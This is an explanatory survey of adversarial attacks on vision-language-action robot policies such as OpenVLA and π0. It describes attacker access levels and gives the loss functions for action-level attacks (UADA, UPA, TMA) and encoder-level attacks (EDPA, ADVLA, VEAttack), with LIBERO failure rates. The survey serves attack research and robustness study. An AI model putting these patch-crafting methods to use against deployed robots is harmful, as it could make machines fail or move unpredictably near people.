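# Attacking Robot Policies Through Their Vision Encoders

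## What does a robot policy inherit from a pretrained vision encoder?

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot policy built on a vision-language model. It takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start from a model already trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on recordings of robots at work, because such recordings are scarce. *OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced a much-studied open policy of the same name, reports that even the largest collections contain 100,000 to 1 million examples.

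A robot policy inherits its vision encoder, the pretrained network that turns an image into a list of vectors. Open policies mostly reuse a few encoders, mainly SigLIP, DINOv2 and CLIP, whose weights anyone can download, including people looking for images that make the encoder fail. One such image is the adversarial patch, a small printed or pasted picture optimised to make a model fail when it is in the camera's view. In an action-level attack, the attacker optimises the patch to change the policy's output movements, while in an embedding-level attack, the attacker optimises it only to change the encoder's output. If embedding-level attacks work, open policies that reuse the same encoder may share a weakness. How widely they share it depends partly on how much of the public encoder remains unchanged in the finished policies.

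### From one camera frame to seven numbers

In one example task, a robot arm at a table is told to "put eggplant into pot" while a fixed camera films the scene. OpenVLA receives one frame of 224 by 224 pixels. It divides the frame into a grid of 16 by 16 squares, each 14 pixels wide, and passes them through two separate encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Each encoder returns 256 vectors, called image tokens, one per square. OpenVLA joins the two tokens for each square end to end into one longer token. Together, the encoders have about 600 million of the model's 7 billion parameters. Training on images of 384 by 384 pixels took three times as long, and the developers found no gain in performance.

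The projector, a small network, then converts each image token into a vector of 4,096 numbers, the form the language model reads. (*OpenVLA* and *ROCKET* (2026), which builds on the OpenVLA model, describe a projector with two layers, while *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) describes one with three.) The language model, Llama 2, reads these vectors together with the instruction and writes its answer one token at a time, as it would write a sentence.

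OpenVLA outputs each robot action as seven tokens. Three give the change in the gripper's position along the x, y and z axes, three give the change in its rotation, and the last opens or closes it. OpenVLA replaces the 256 least-used entries in Llama's vocabulary with these action tokens. For each of the seven values, the 256 tokens represent equal-width bins between the 1st and 99th percentiles of that value in the training data, so a few extreme movements don't widen the bins.

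The action head, the last stage of a policy, turns internal states into movements. In OpenVLA, it consists of the language model's output layer and a lookup that converts bins back to numbers. After the arm moves, the camera captures a new frame and the cycle repeats, about six times a second on a high-end consumer graphics card.

The base model gets all its information about the scene from those 256 image tokens. It takes a single image and no proprioception (the robot's own measurement of its joint positions), so if the tokens are corrupted, the layers after the projector receive no other data that could reveal the error. Researchers have kept building on this design. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), for example, adapts OpenVLA to write out its reasoning before the action tokens but leaves the encoders and the seven-number action unchanged.

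### How CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 learned to describe images

CLIP is the oldest of the three. It trains two networks, one for images and one for text, on pictures and their captions. Within each batch, training pulls the vector for a picture towards the vector for its own caption and pushes it away from the vectors for the other captions. SigLIP also trains on pictures and captions, but it uses a sigmoid function to classify each picture-caption pair separately as a match or not, whereas CLIP ranks all the captions in the batch against each other. *Unveiling the Potential of Vision-Language-Action Models with Open-Ended Multimodal Instructions* (2025), which builds a policy on SigLIP, describes it as a CLIP model with a more effective loss.

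Both objectives reward whatever helps to tell one caption from another, such as which objects are present and what kind of scene it is. They give little reward for things that captions seldom mention. A caption might read "a cup on a table", but it will rarely include details a robot needs, such as which way the handle points or how far the cup is from the edge.

DINOv2 is trained without captions, so nothing in its training ties image features to words. Two copies of a network, a student and a slowly updated teacher, receive different crops of the same picture, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The student also learns to fill in hidden squares of the picture. This training favours features that stay stable across crops and carry detail about each square.

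OpenVLA combines SigLIP, for higher-level meaning, with DINOv2, for low-level spatial information. In early trials, a policy built on Prismatic, the vision-language model that fuses these two encoders, had a success rate roughly 10 percentage points higher than one built on LLaVA, another vision-language model. The paper attributes the gain to the fused encoder's better spatial reasoning. This is plausible, but the trials changed the entire vision-language model, so they cannot isolate how much the encoder contributed.

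None of the three objectives rewards an encoder for producing the same representation when someone adds an adversarial image to the scene. The training data covers ordinary variation in photographs well, but not deliberate interference. A policy that uses the encoder unchanged inherits this limitation.

### Which policies share an encoder, and how far they change it

Most robot policies change the pretrained encoder during training. Earlier work on vision-language models had found that freezing the encoder typically gives better results, presumably because it protects features learned from a huge number of images. But OpenVLA reports that retraining the encoder was crucial for robot control, and suggests this may be because the pretrained version lacks the fine spatial detail that precise control needs.

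OpenVLA: An Open-Source Vision-Language-Action Model also reports success rates for adapting a finished policy, a smaller version of OpenVLA with SigLIP as its only encoder, to a new robot set-up. Retraining all of the policy's weights gave 69.7%, and retraining everything except the encoder gave 47.0%. Retraining only the language model's last layer and vocabulary vectors gave 30.3%, and retraining the encoder as well raised that to 62.1%. So retraining the encoder and a small part of the language model worked better than retraining the whole language model with the encoder frozen. That 15-point difference is suggestive, since each variant had 33 attempts and standard errors were around 7 points. The gap between full retraining and a frozen encoder is firmer. The policy had already trained on robot data, so its frozen encoder was no longer the publicly available SigLIP.

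Kim, Finn and Liang made the OpenVLA-OFT policy by fine-tuning OpenVLA, a public base model. OpenVLA-OFT runs the same pair of encoders on each camera view, including the view from the robot's wrist camera, with 256 image tokens per view. It adds proprioception as an input and replaces the action tokens with a four-layer network that outputs continuous action values for several time steps at once. The fine-tuning uses LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights.

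Physical Intelligence's *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) starts from PaliGemma, an open vision-language model that combines a 400-million-parameter SigLIP encoder with the language model Gemma (*PaliGemma*, 2024). *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) also identifies π0's encoder as SigLIP-based. The policy takes two or three camera images and the joint angles as input, and a separate 300-million-parameter network, the "action expert", turns random noise into a sequence of 50 future actions over ten refinement steps. Its successor, *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), keeps the general design but mixes captioning, question answering and object localisation on web images into the robot training. Some of the caption-like training that shaped SigLIP therefore continues while the policy learns to move.

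| Policy | Vision encoder | Training on robot data | Action head |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (2024) | DINOv2 and SigLIP | Encoder retrained with the rest of the model | Language model's output layer, 256 bins per value |
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | DINOv2 and SigLIP, taken from OpenVLA | Starts from OpenVLA's retrained encoder, then LoRA fine-tuning of the policy | Four-layer network, continuous values |
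| π0 (2024) | SigLIP, through PaliGemma | PaliGemma trained further on robot data | Separate action expert |
| π0.5 (2025) | SigLIP, through PaliGemma | Robot data mixed with web images and text | Action tokens first, action expert added later |

All four encoders descend from SigLIP, and two also descend from DINOv2, but further training can make them differ from the public copies. OpenVLA's encoder went through 27 passes over its robot dataset. π0 was also trained further as a whole model, but we can't tell from this alone how far its encoder has moved from the public copy. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT are much more closely related than OpenVLA and π0, and this difference would matter to an attacker.

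### What an attacker needs to make a patch

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the act of pasting a patch into an image as

$$v' = (1-p)\odot v + p\odot\delta$$

Here $v$ is the clean image, $\delta$ is the patch, $p$ is a mask with the value 1 where the patch sits and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The formula replaces only the pixels under the patch, which makes the attack practical. Many classic attacks add faint noise to the entire image, which requires control over the camera feed, whereas a patch requires only a printer and access to the table. Patches in this research are usually 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of a 224 by 224 frame. On OpenVLA's grid, a patch of that size touches between 16 and 25 of the 256 squares, depending on where it lands.

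To make the patch, the attacker keeps the model's weights fixed and trains the pixels instead. Starting from random pixels, the attacker uses gradients to work out how each pixel should change to make the model's output worse. Repeating this over many frames gives one patch that works across scenes. Computing the gradients requires access to some model's internals.

An attacker with access to the whole model can backpropagate an error from the output action through the language model, projector and encoder to the pixels. Action-level attacks need this end-to-end gradient.

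An attacker with only the encoder can still measure how far a patch moves the image tokens from their clean values. Xu and colleagues designed their attack, EDPA, for this case. But their "visual encoder" includes the projector, and EDPA also uses the vectors for the words in the instruction, so an attacker needs somewhat more than a downloaded copy of SigLIP.

A third attacker has neither of these but has a related public model, such as the base model that a company fine-tuned into its private policy. The attacker makes the patch on this surrogate and uses it against the victim. The attack works only if the patch transfers, meaning that it also affects a model other than the one it was made on.

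Finally, an attacker may have no access to the model's internals and see only how the robot behaves. The attacker must then use trial and error, or make a patch on a public model and hope it also works on the robot.

These distinctions are a little artificial for an open policy, since anyone who can download OpenVLA's encoder can also download the rest of OpenVLA. Encoder-only access matters most when the victim policy is private but its developers built it on a public encoder. The attacker then has the original encoder while the robot runs a retrained one, so the attack is partly a transfer problem.

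### Three attacks on the action values

The standard point of comparison is *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024), in which Wang, Han and colleagues designed three action-level attacks on OpenVLA that can push its failure rate close to 100% in simulation. They started from the observation that making the model choose any wrong action bin is inefficient. Neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007, so a model can choose the wrong bin for every value and still move the arm almost correctly.

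The Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack, UADA, therefore aims for the largest possible error. For each action value $i$ it looks up the correct answer and finds the end of the allowed range that lies furthest from it, $y_{adv}^i$. If the correct answer is bin 200 of 256, the goal becomes the bottom bin. It then has to measure how close the model has come to that goal. The model's single most likely bin is a poor guide, since a small change in the patch usually leaves it where it was. UADA takes the average of all bins instead, weighted by the probability the model gives to each, and calls this $y_{soft}^i$. The attacker adjusts the patch to minimise

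$$L_{UADA} = \mathbb{E}\sum_i \left(y_{soft}^i - y_{adv}^i\right)^2$$

averaged over the training frames.

The Untargeted Position-aware Attack, UPA, works only on the first three values, the ones that set the direction in which the gripper travels. Write $a$ for the correct movement and $a'$ for the movement the model outputs when the patch is in view. UPA minimises

$$L_{UPA} = \mathbb{E}\left(\alpha\,\frac{a'\cdot a}{\|a'\|\,\|a\|} + \frac{\beta}{\|a'-a\|}\right)$$

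The first term is the cosine of the angle between the two movements, and it is lowest when the gripper moves in the opposite direction. The second term shrinks as the two movements grow further apart. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two terms. A small deflection at each step is enough in principle, because the errors add up over a task.

The Targeted Manipulation Attack (TMA) pushes the model towards an action chosen in advance. It minimises the cross-entropy between the model's prediction and a chosen bin, which is the usual loss for training a classifier, with the attacker's choice in place of the correct answer. In their main tests, Wang and colleagues chose zero to stop the arm moving in one degree of freedom, and its range of motion along the attacked axis became much smaller. Attacking rotation about the x axis had less effect, probably because many of the tasks don't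 need it.

To test whether UADA's added complexity was useful, Wang and colleagues compared it with an attack that simply pushes the model off the correct bin. UADA sent the arm further off course, with an error on the three position values of 17.9% of the largest possible error, compared with 11.4% for the simpler attack.

UADA relies on OpenVLA's tokens standing for ordered magnitudes, and UPA depends on knowing which outputs steer the arm. Both require gradients through the entire model. An attacker would have to rework both attacks for a policy with a different action head, such as π0. Xu and colleagues give this as their reason for not testing them on OpenVLA-OFT and π0.

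### Measuring failure in LIBERO

Nearly all of this work uses LIBERO, a simulator in which a virtual Franka Emika Panda arm does household-style manipulation tasks. Researchers use four of its task suites. Spatial varies the layout, Object varies the objects, Goal varies what the robot should achieve, and Long has tasks with several steps. Each suite has ten tasks and 500 expert demonstrations for training. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT have a separate fine-tuned version for each suite, while one version of π0 covers all four.

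A normal test runs every task 50 times, for 500 attempts per suite, and counts an attempt as failed if the robot has not finished within a fixed number of steps. The failure rate is 100% minus the success rate, and it is above zero even without an attack. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, OpenVLA with no patch in view failed in 11.6% of attempts on Object and 46.3% on Long, and averaged 23.5% over the four suites. An attack on Long can therefore add at most about 54 points. A 60% failure rate under attack would be an increase of about 48 points on Object but only about 14 on Long.

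A patch can also do harm simply by hiding the pot or by being an object absent from the policy's training data. To separate this from the effect of optimisation, researchers run the same test with a noise patch, which is a patch of random pixels of the same size. Any effect the optimised patch has beyond that of the noise patch comes from the optimisation.

Noise-patch controls vary between papers. Wang and colleagues placed theirs where it did not cover the objects or the robot, and it raised OpenVLA's average failure rate from 23.5% to 28.3%. Xu and colleagues also used Gaussian noise and tested OpenVLA's LIBERO derivatives, but their average failure rate rose from 25.3% to 46.7%. Placement is the most likely explanation, since Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their patches may sometimes cover important objects. The gap is so large that subtracting one group's noise result from the other's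 attack result would be meaningless. A fairer comparison puts the noise patch exactly where the optimised patch goes. *RefCloth* (2026), which studies adversarial tablecloths, does this in its tests of EDPA by giving the learned and random patches identical coordinates in every episode.

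## How can an attack work without touching the action head?

The action head never receives the camera image and instead relies on the language model's output, which depends on the image tokens and the instruction. An attacker who changes the image tokens enough therefore also changes the robot's movements, without needing to know how the policy encodes them. TMA can hold a joint still, but an attacker who works only on the tokens can make the policy fail without being able to choose how.

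*RefCloth* tests how much the action head's gradients add to an attack on X-VLA, a policy whose vision encoder comes from Florence-2, a different family from SigLIP and DINOv2. The researchers optimised one tablecloth pattern against the complete policy and another only to shift the internal representations of its vision-language model, with no gradients from the action head. The first pattern lowered the success rate by 76.9 percentage points on average and the second by 78.4, from a starting point near 98%. The first was stronger on the Spatial suite, leaving 0.4% of attempts successful compared with 16% for the second, but weaker on Object, with 12.4% compared with 7%. These results suggest that an attacker loses little by ignoring the action head. They don't show that a small patch made on the encoder alone would do as well, because a tablecloth fills much more of the view than a sticker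 and the vision-language model includes more than the encoder.

### Encoder attacks before robot policies

Encoder attacks started outside robotics. AdvCLIP (2023) optimised a single patch against CLIP-type encoders to disrupt any task later built on them. *Adversarial Illusions* (2024) altered an image or a sound until its vector was close to one the attacker had chosen, such as the vector of an unrelated sentence. *AnyAttack* (2025) trained a network to produce such changes without labelled data. Xu and colleagues cite the last two among the studies that led them to expect the same weakness in VLAs, because VLAs build on vision-language models.

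*PA-Attack* (2026) explains why the encoder is an attractive target. Developers use the same CLIP encoder with many language models, and every task involving the image depends on the encoder's output. The encoder is also much smaller than the language model, so attacking it takes less compute.

*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) tested how far an attacker can get with the encoder alone against vision-language models that caption pictures and answer questions about them. The attacker has the picture and the weights of the CLIP encoder, but no access to the language model, the question or the correct answer. The attacker may change every pixel, but only by up to 4 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which is hard for a person to notice.

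Averaged over three models, the caption score on the COCO dataset fell 94.5%, from 104.8 to 5.8. Accuracy on TextVQA, which asks about text in pictures, fell 75.7%, from 33.3% to 8.1%. On VQAv2, which asks more general questions, accuracy fell proportionally less, from 66.2% to 36.3%. Mei and colleagues suggest that this is because the models attend more to the text and less to the image when answering questions than when writing captions. A robot policy is probably closer to the captioning case, because the instruction stays the same throughout a task while the scene changes.

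The paper also tests which of the encoder's outputs the attacker should distort. Besides the image tokens, CLIP's encoder returns a class token, one vector that summarises the whole picture. Earlier attacks aimed at the class token, but the language models in these systems take the image tokens as input. Mei and colleagues calculate that a disturbance aimed at the class token reaches the image tokens with at most about $3/\sqrt{n}$ of its strength, where $n$ is the number of image tokens, which is less than a fifth for 256 tokens. Attacking the image tokens was also more effective in their experiments. On one model with a clean caption score of 115.5, attacking the class token lowered the score to 25.5, and attacking the image tokens lowered it to 7.1. Attacking both was slightly less effective than attacking the image tokens alone, with a score of 10.5.

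The choice of distortion measure also matters. When Mei and colleagues maximised the Euclidean distance between clean and disturbed tokens, the caption score was still 39.6, but it was 7.1 when they minimised cosine similarity. They think an attack using Euclidean distance can concentrate its effect on a few dimensions that the projector may barely use, whereas one using cosine similarity changes the direction of the whole vector. EDPA and ADVLA, the two main encoder attacks on robot policies, also use cosine similarity.

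A distorted token still has to pass through the projector, which could in principle cancel the distortion. Mei and colleagues prove that a projector with a single linear layer can't do this if its weight matrix has no zero singular values. The change after the projector is then at least the change in the tokens times the smallest singular value, which is how much the matrix scales the direction it shrinks most. That factor could be tiny, though, and the proof doesn't directly apply to OpenVLA's projector, which has more than one layer. EDPA and ADVLA avoid this problem by measuring the distortion after the projector.

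VEAttack was much less effective when the victim had a different encoder. Even when each pixel could change by a larger amount, up to 16 steps, images made on CLIP lowered Qwen-VL's caption score only from 138.5 to 131.2, though MiniGPT-4's fell from 96.7 to 55.2. They also had almost no effect on FARE, a copy of CLIP that its developers had retrained to resist adversarial images, where the score fell from 102.4 to 100.4. In the other direction, images made on FARE cut the score of a model with the original CLIP from 115.5 to 38.7. Mei and colleagues think that a resistant encoder forces the attacker to find larger changes in meaning, which then carry over to weaker encoders. So an attack may not transfer even between encoders with a shared ancestor. But robot developers retrain their encoders for a different purpose than resisting attacks, so FARE is only a rough guide to what happens in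 OpenVLA.

### The two losses of EDPA

Xu and colleagues published EDPA (Embedding Disruption Patch Attack) in October 2025. Unlike VEAttack, it confines the change to a patch and reuses that patch across many frames. The attacker optimises the patch to maximise two losses.

The first is the patch contrastive loss. Write $z_i$ for the image token of square $i$ in the clean image and $z'_i$ for the token of the same square once the patch is in view, both measured after the projector. With $N$ image tokens, the loss is

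$$L_{patch} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\left(\cos(z_i, z'_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\left(\cos(z_i, z'_j)/\tau\right)}$$

For each clean token, the formula computes its similarity to every token of the patched image. The fraction is the share of the total that belongs to the token's own counterpart, and the constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the highest similarity dominates. The loss is small when every clean token most resembles its own counterpart, and it grows when the counterpart moves away or other tokens come closer. The attacker maximises this loss, whereas CLIP's training minimises a loss of the same form.

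The second is the image-instruction alignment loss. With $w_j$ for the vector of the $j$-th word of the instruction and $M$ for the number of words (strictly, language tokens, since the model splits some words into pieces), it is

$$L_{align} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left|\cos(z_i, w_j) - \cos(z'_i, w_j)\right|$$

This is the average absolute change in similarity between squares and words. Increases and decreases both count, so the attacker gains as much by making bare table resemble the word "eggplant" as by making the eggplant stop resembling it.

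The patch $\delta$ then maximises the weighted sum of the two losses over the frames in the dataset:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha_1 L_{patch} + (1-\alpha_1)L_{align}\right]$$

None of the three formulas includes an action. In their main tests, Xu and colleagues set $\alpha_1$ to 0.8. They also rescale each loss by a running average of its size, because otherwise the loss with larger values would dominate regardless of the weight.

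### An example with three image tokens

Suppose an image has only three squares, one showing an eggplant, one a pot and one bare table, and the instruction has only two words, "eggplant" and "pot". A vector of two numbers represents each square and each word. The clean image tokens are (1, 0) for the eggplant, (0, 1) for the pot and (−1, 0) for the table. The word "eggplant" is (1, 0) and "pot" is (0, 1). Real vectors have thousands of numbers and never line up this neatly.

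Now someone lays a patch on the bare table. The table token becomes (1, 0). The patch doesn't cover the eggplant, but the eggplant token also moves, to (0.5, 0.87), because each layer of the encoder mixes information between squares. The pot token stays where it was.

Xu and colleagues give no value for $\tau$, so this example uses 0.5. The clean eggplant token's similarities to the three patched tokens are 0.5, 0 and 1. Dividing by 0.5 and taking exponentials gives 2.72, 1 and 7.39, which add up to 11.11. The token's own counterpart has a share of 2.72 out of 11.11, or 0.24, and the negative logarithm of that share is 1.41. The same calculation gives the other rows.

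| Clean token | Similarity to patched eggplant token | To patched pot token | To patched table token | Loss term without patch | Loss term with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggplant | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.14 | 1.41 |
| Pot | 0.87 | 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Table | −0.50 | 0 | −1 | 0.14 | 2.41 |
| Average | | | | 0.18 | 1.49 |

The pot token hasn't moved, but its loss term rises from 0.24 to 0.64 because the eggplant token is now close to it. The loss therefore increases with confusion between squares as well as with distance from the clean image. Making all three tokens identical would have given a loss of only ln 3, or 1.10, so swapping the contents of squares raises the loss more than erasing the differences between them.

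For the second loss, the similarities between squares and words are as follows.

| Square | "eggplant", before | "eggplant", after | "pot", before | "pot", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggplant | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Pot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Table | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The six changes are 0.50, 0.87, 0, 0, 2 and 0, and their average is 0.56. Without a patch, this loss is zero. If we leave out the rescaling, the weighted sum rises from 0.14 to 0.8 × 1.49 + 0.2 × 0.56 = 1.30.

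After the patch is added, the best match for the word "eggplant" is a bare piece of table, and the image square with the real eggplant looks more like a pot. The language model can therefore work perfectly and still send the arm to the wrong place.

### What the attacker needs, and what the ablation adds

To run EDPA, an attacker needs the weights of the policy's encoder and projector, the language model's table of word vectors, and some camera frames with their instructions. The frames can come from tasks other than the one under attack. Patches that Xu and colleagues made on frames from the Spatial suite kept much of their effect on the other three suites. The attacker doesn't need to know the action format, the type of robot, or the rest of the language model's weights. The attack works the same way on OpenVLA and π0, even though their action heads differ, because EDPA doesn't use the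 action head.

Xu and colleagues compare these requirements with those of UADA and UPA, and list EDPA as needing no prior knowledge of the victim. That slightly understates what the attacker needs, which is at least to know which encoder and projector the victim uses and to have copies of them. In the main tests, the copies came from the victim itself, after its developers had fine-tuned it on LIBERO, and not from the public SigLIP.

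Xu and colleagues varied the weight $\alpha_1$ from 0 (only the alignment loss) to 1 (only the contrastive loss), which shows whether both losses are necessary. Every value produced effective patches against OpenVLA, but OpenVLA fails almost completely under any of these attacks, so we can't compare the two losses on it. On OpenVLA-OFT the differences were small, with the highest failure rate at 0.2. On π0 the failure rate rose clearly with the weight on the contrastive loss. At $\alpha_1 = 1$ the formula no longer includes the word vectors, so the encoder and projector seem to be enough to attack π0. Xu and colleagues had added the contrastive loss because some VLAs relate images to instructions poorly, and disturbing that relation in those models would achieve little.

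### Two meanings of "model-agnostic"

The EDPA paper's title calls the attack model-agnostic. One meaning of this is that an attacker can rerun the same method on any model. Xu and colleagues show this for three policies, OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, making new patches for each. For the two policies that also have a wrist camera, they make a separate patch for each camera view.

Transfer can also mean that one finished patch works on many models. This is a much stronger claim, and it matters more to an attacker who doesn't have the victim's weights. Lu, Yu and colleagues write in *When Robots Obey the Patch* that most existing patches overfit to a single model and fail when the attacker has no access to the victim's internals. They try to learn one physical patch that transfers between policies.

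EDPA only partly meets the second definition. *RefCloth* reran the official EDPA code on OpenVLA-OFT and tested the two resulting patches, each 57 by 57 pixels, unchanged on other policies. With these patches, π0 succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 73% with random patches in the same positions, and π0.5 succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 87%. These effects are real, but far from the near-total failure that the same method causes when run on OpenVLA itself. Readers who take "model-agnostic" to mean that a finished patch will work on any model will overestimate the attack.

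### Where the instruction words attend

The language model connects words to the scene through attention. In each layer, every word of the instruction gathers information from the image tokens and the other tokens, with a weight for each token. The weights add up to one, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others.

Xu and colleagues plotted these weights for OpenVLA, averaged over all attention heads, for three sample words from the instruction. They compared a clean image, an image with a patch of Gaussian noise and an image with an EDPA patch, always placing the patch in the top left corner.

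When the image is clean, the words in the first layer attend to the robot arm and other prominent objects. The noise patch changes this only slightly. With the EDPA patch, attention concentrates on the corner, and the arm and the objects receive much less. In the last layer, attention is more localised even for the clean image, but the EDPA patch still draws a disproportionate share. Xu and colleagues conclude on their project page that the patch redirects attention across multiple layers.

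The first layer is the more informative of the two because the language model has done almost no processing by then, so the fault must already be in the image tokens. The word vectors there are also close to the ones the alignment loss uses, which may be part of why the patch attracts them. The match isn't exact, because attention multiplies the vectors by learned matrices before comparing them, and the loss doesn't include those matrices.

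The patch plausibly does more than hide part of the scene, since a noise patch in the same corner barely changes the attention maps. But the maps cover only a few words on one policy, and heavy attention to a region doesn't prove that the region caused the wrong movement.

### ADVLA: faint changes to each frame

*ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), published a month after EDPA, makes faint changes to the pixels of each camera frame instead of adding a visible patch. The changes make the tokens after the projector point in a different direction. The loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the clean and the disturbed tokens. It uses no instruction words and doesn't compare tokens with each other, so the method is close to VEAttack, except that it measures the distortion after the projector.

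| Attack | Model attacked | Change to the image | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VEAttack | Vision-language models | Faint, up to every pixel, made anew for each image | Vision encoder |
| EDPA | OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 | Visible patch, reused across frames | Encoder, projector, word vectors |
| ADVLA | OpenVLA | Faint, all or part of the frame, made anew for each frame | Encoder, projector, access to the camera feed |

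Changing each pixel value by at most 4 steps raised OpenVLA's average failure rate on LIBERO to 100%. Random noise of the same strength gave 25.2%, barely above the rate on clean images, so almost all of the increase came from optimising the changes. With a limit of 2 steps the failure rate was 39%, but that test also gave the attack less time to optimise, so the smaller limit may not explain the whole difference.

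A variant of ADVLA uses the attention map of one of OpenVLA's two encoders to pick the tenth of the squares with the highest attention, and changes only those. The failure rate was still 100%. A tenth of the grid is about 25 squares, roughly as many as an EDPA patch touches. EDPA can use any colours, on squares that have nothing to do with the task. ADVLA can change the colours only slightly, but it chooses squares that the encoder already relies on, and Zhang and colleagues note that these mostly show the robot arm.

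ADVLA is also fast. Each round of optimisation takes about 0.06 seconds, whereas Zhang and colleagues needed about 15 hours to make one UADA patch on the same type of graphics card. This comparison somewhat overstates ADVLA's speed advantage, because an attacker makes a patch once and can then leave it in the scene, but has to run ADVLA again for every frame.

The threat models of EDPA and ADVLA differ more than their failure rates do. An EDPA patch has to be visible to the camera, so a person near the robot could notice and remove it. ADVLA's changes are hard to see, but Zhang and colleagues tested them only on digital images, and an attacker would have to alter the images between the camera and the policy for the whole task. Someone with that access could just as well replace the frames with an old recording. Faint changes have an advantage over a recording only if a person or a detector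 is also watching the feed.

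## How much damage does an embedding-level attack do?

An embedding-level patch stops a robot running OpenVLA from completing any task. It does less damage to newer policies, though two research groups disagree about how much less.

Xu and colleagues tested EDPA on all four LIBERO suites. Each failure rate is an average over 1,500 attempts, the usual 500 per suite repeated with three random seeds. They optimised each patch, of the usual 50 by 50 pixels, on the same fine-tuned policy that they then attacked, for up to 50,000 steps with 16 frames per step. Each cell below gives three failure rates in percent, for clean images, a noise patch and an EDPA patch.

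| Suite | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1 / 34.8 / 100 | 1.4 / 8.1 / 39.7 | 3.5 / 4.0 / 29.8 |
| Object | 12.0 / 39.2 / 100 | 2.0 / 15.9 / 52.3 | 2.3 / 4.3 / 39.5 |
| Goal | 26.9 / 37.9 / 100 | 2.8 / 5.1 / 80.8 | 12.0 / 17.5 / 44.3 |
| Long | 48.1 / 74.9 / 100 | 4.9 / 28.1 / 86.4 | 40.8 / 51.9 / 70.7 |
| Average | 25.3 / 46.7 / 100 | 2.8 / 14.3 / 64.8 | 14.7 / 19.4 / 46.1 |

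With the optimised patch, OpenVLA failed every attempt. Its average failure rate rose by 74.7 percentage points, but a patch of random pixels alone accounts for about 21 of those. On the Long tasks, random pixels made the robot fail three times in four, so the optimised patch could add only 25 points.

The other two policies are more informative, because noise patches hardly affect them in several suites. On Goal, OpenVLA-OFT failed 5.1% of the time with a noise patch and 80.8% with an EDPA patch, so the optimisation caused nearly all of that damage. Across the four suites, EDPA raised the failure rate of OpenVLA-OFT by 62.0 points and that of π0 by 31.4. The increase for π0 was between 26 and 37 points in every suite. For OpenVLA-OFT, it ranged from 38 points on Spatial to more than 80 on Long, where the robot has more steps in which to go wrong.

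### Why OpenVLA can't show which attack is stronger

Xu and colleagues also ran UADA and UPA, two of the action-level attacks, on OpenVLA. Both caused failure rates between 92% and 99.6%, depending on the suite, and averaged 97.4%. EDPA's 100% is slightly higher, but all three are too close to the maximum for the ranking to mean much.

The largest gap between EDPA and UADA is 7.5 points, on Object, where UADA reached 92.5%. Wang and colleagues, who designed UADA, had measured 100% on the same suite with a patch made on Long. For UPA on Object, the later test gave the higher figure, 92.1% compared with 77.8% in the original paper. The gap between EDPA and UADA is therefore no larger than the differences between the two groups' results for the same attack.

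Even the simpler attack that Wang and colleagues compared with UADA made OpenVLA fail 99.5% of the time. UPA caused a larger position error (14.5% against 11.4%) but a lower average failure rate (89.7%), so the failure rate is a poor guide to how far a patch sends the arm off course.

The failure rate also doesn't measure how dangerous a failure is. An arm that hovers until time runs out counts the same as one that hits the table. Wang and colleagues saw irregular movements under UPA, some of which took the gripper out of the camera's view. Xu and colleagues report only failure rates for EDPA, so we don't know whether the attack makes the arm stall or swing.

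A fair comparison needs a policy that survives some of the attacks. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 would be suitable, but Xu and colleagues didn't run UADA or UPA on them. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on robot policies, tested action-level attacks on sturdier policies but left out EDPA. On OpenVLA, UADA and TMA caused 100% failure and UPA 94%. On SpatialVLA, an open policy with added information about 3D positions, the average failure rates were 39% for UADA, 44% for UPA and 55% for TMA. Of the three attacks, only TMA fitted the action format of π0-fast, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens, and it caused 25% failure.

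Li and colleagues attribute these differences to the way each policy turns movements into tokens, and think that simple bins like OpenVLA's are easier to attack. They may be right, but the benchmark's failure rates include attempts that would have failed without a patch, so some of the attacks on the other two policies may have done almost nothing. For a different experiment, Li and colleagues retrained copies of the same policies to respond to a hidden trigger. With no trigger present, the SpatialVLA copies failed in 39 to 43% of attempts and the π0-fast copies in 22 to 25%. These copies are only a rough baseline for the original policies, but UADA's 39% failure rate on SpatialVLA and TMA's 25% on π0-fast are about what we would expect with no attack.

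In the tablecloth test on X-VLA, which is still the closest to a fair comparison, patterns did about equal damage whether or not they were made with the action head's gradients.

### Patch size and cameras

Larger patches do more damage. Xu and colleagues made EDPA patches covering 2%, 4%, 8% and 10% of the image, or squares with sides of roughly 32, 45, 63 and 71 pixels. The average failure rate of all three policies rose with patch size. Wang and colleagues found the same for TMA with patches of 3% to 10%, and the larger patches also brought the arm's movement closer to the attacker's chosen movement. They suggest that a bigger patch gives the attacker more pixels to optimise.

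A bigger patch also hides more of the scene. Neither group describes testing a noise patch at each size, so these tests can't separate the two explanations. The risk of hiding something important was probably greater in the EDPA tests because the two groups placed their patches differently.

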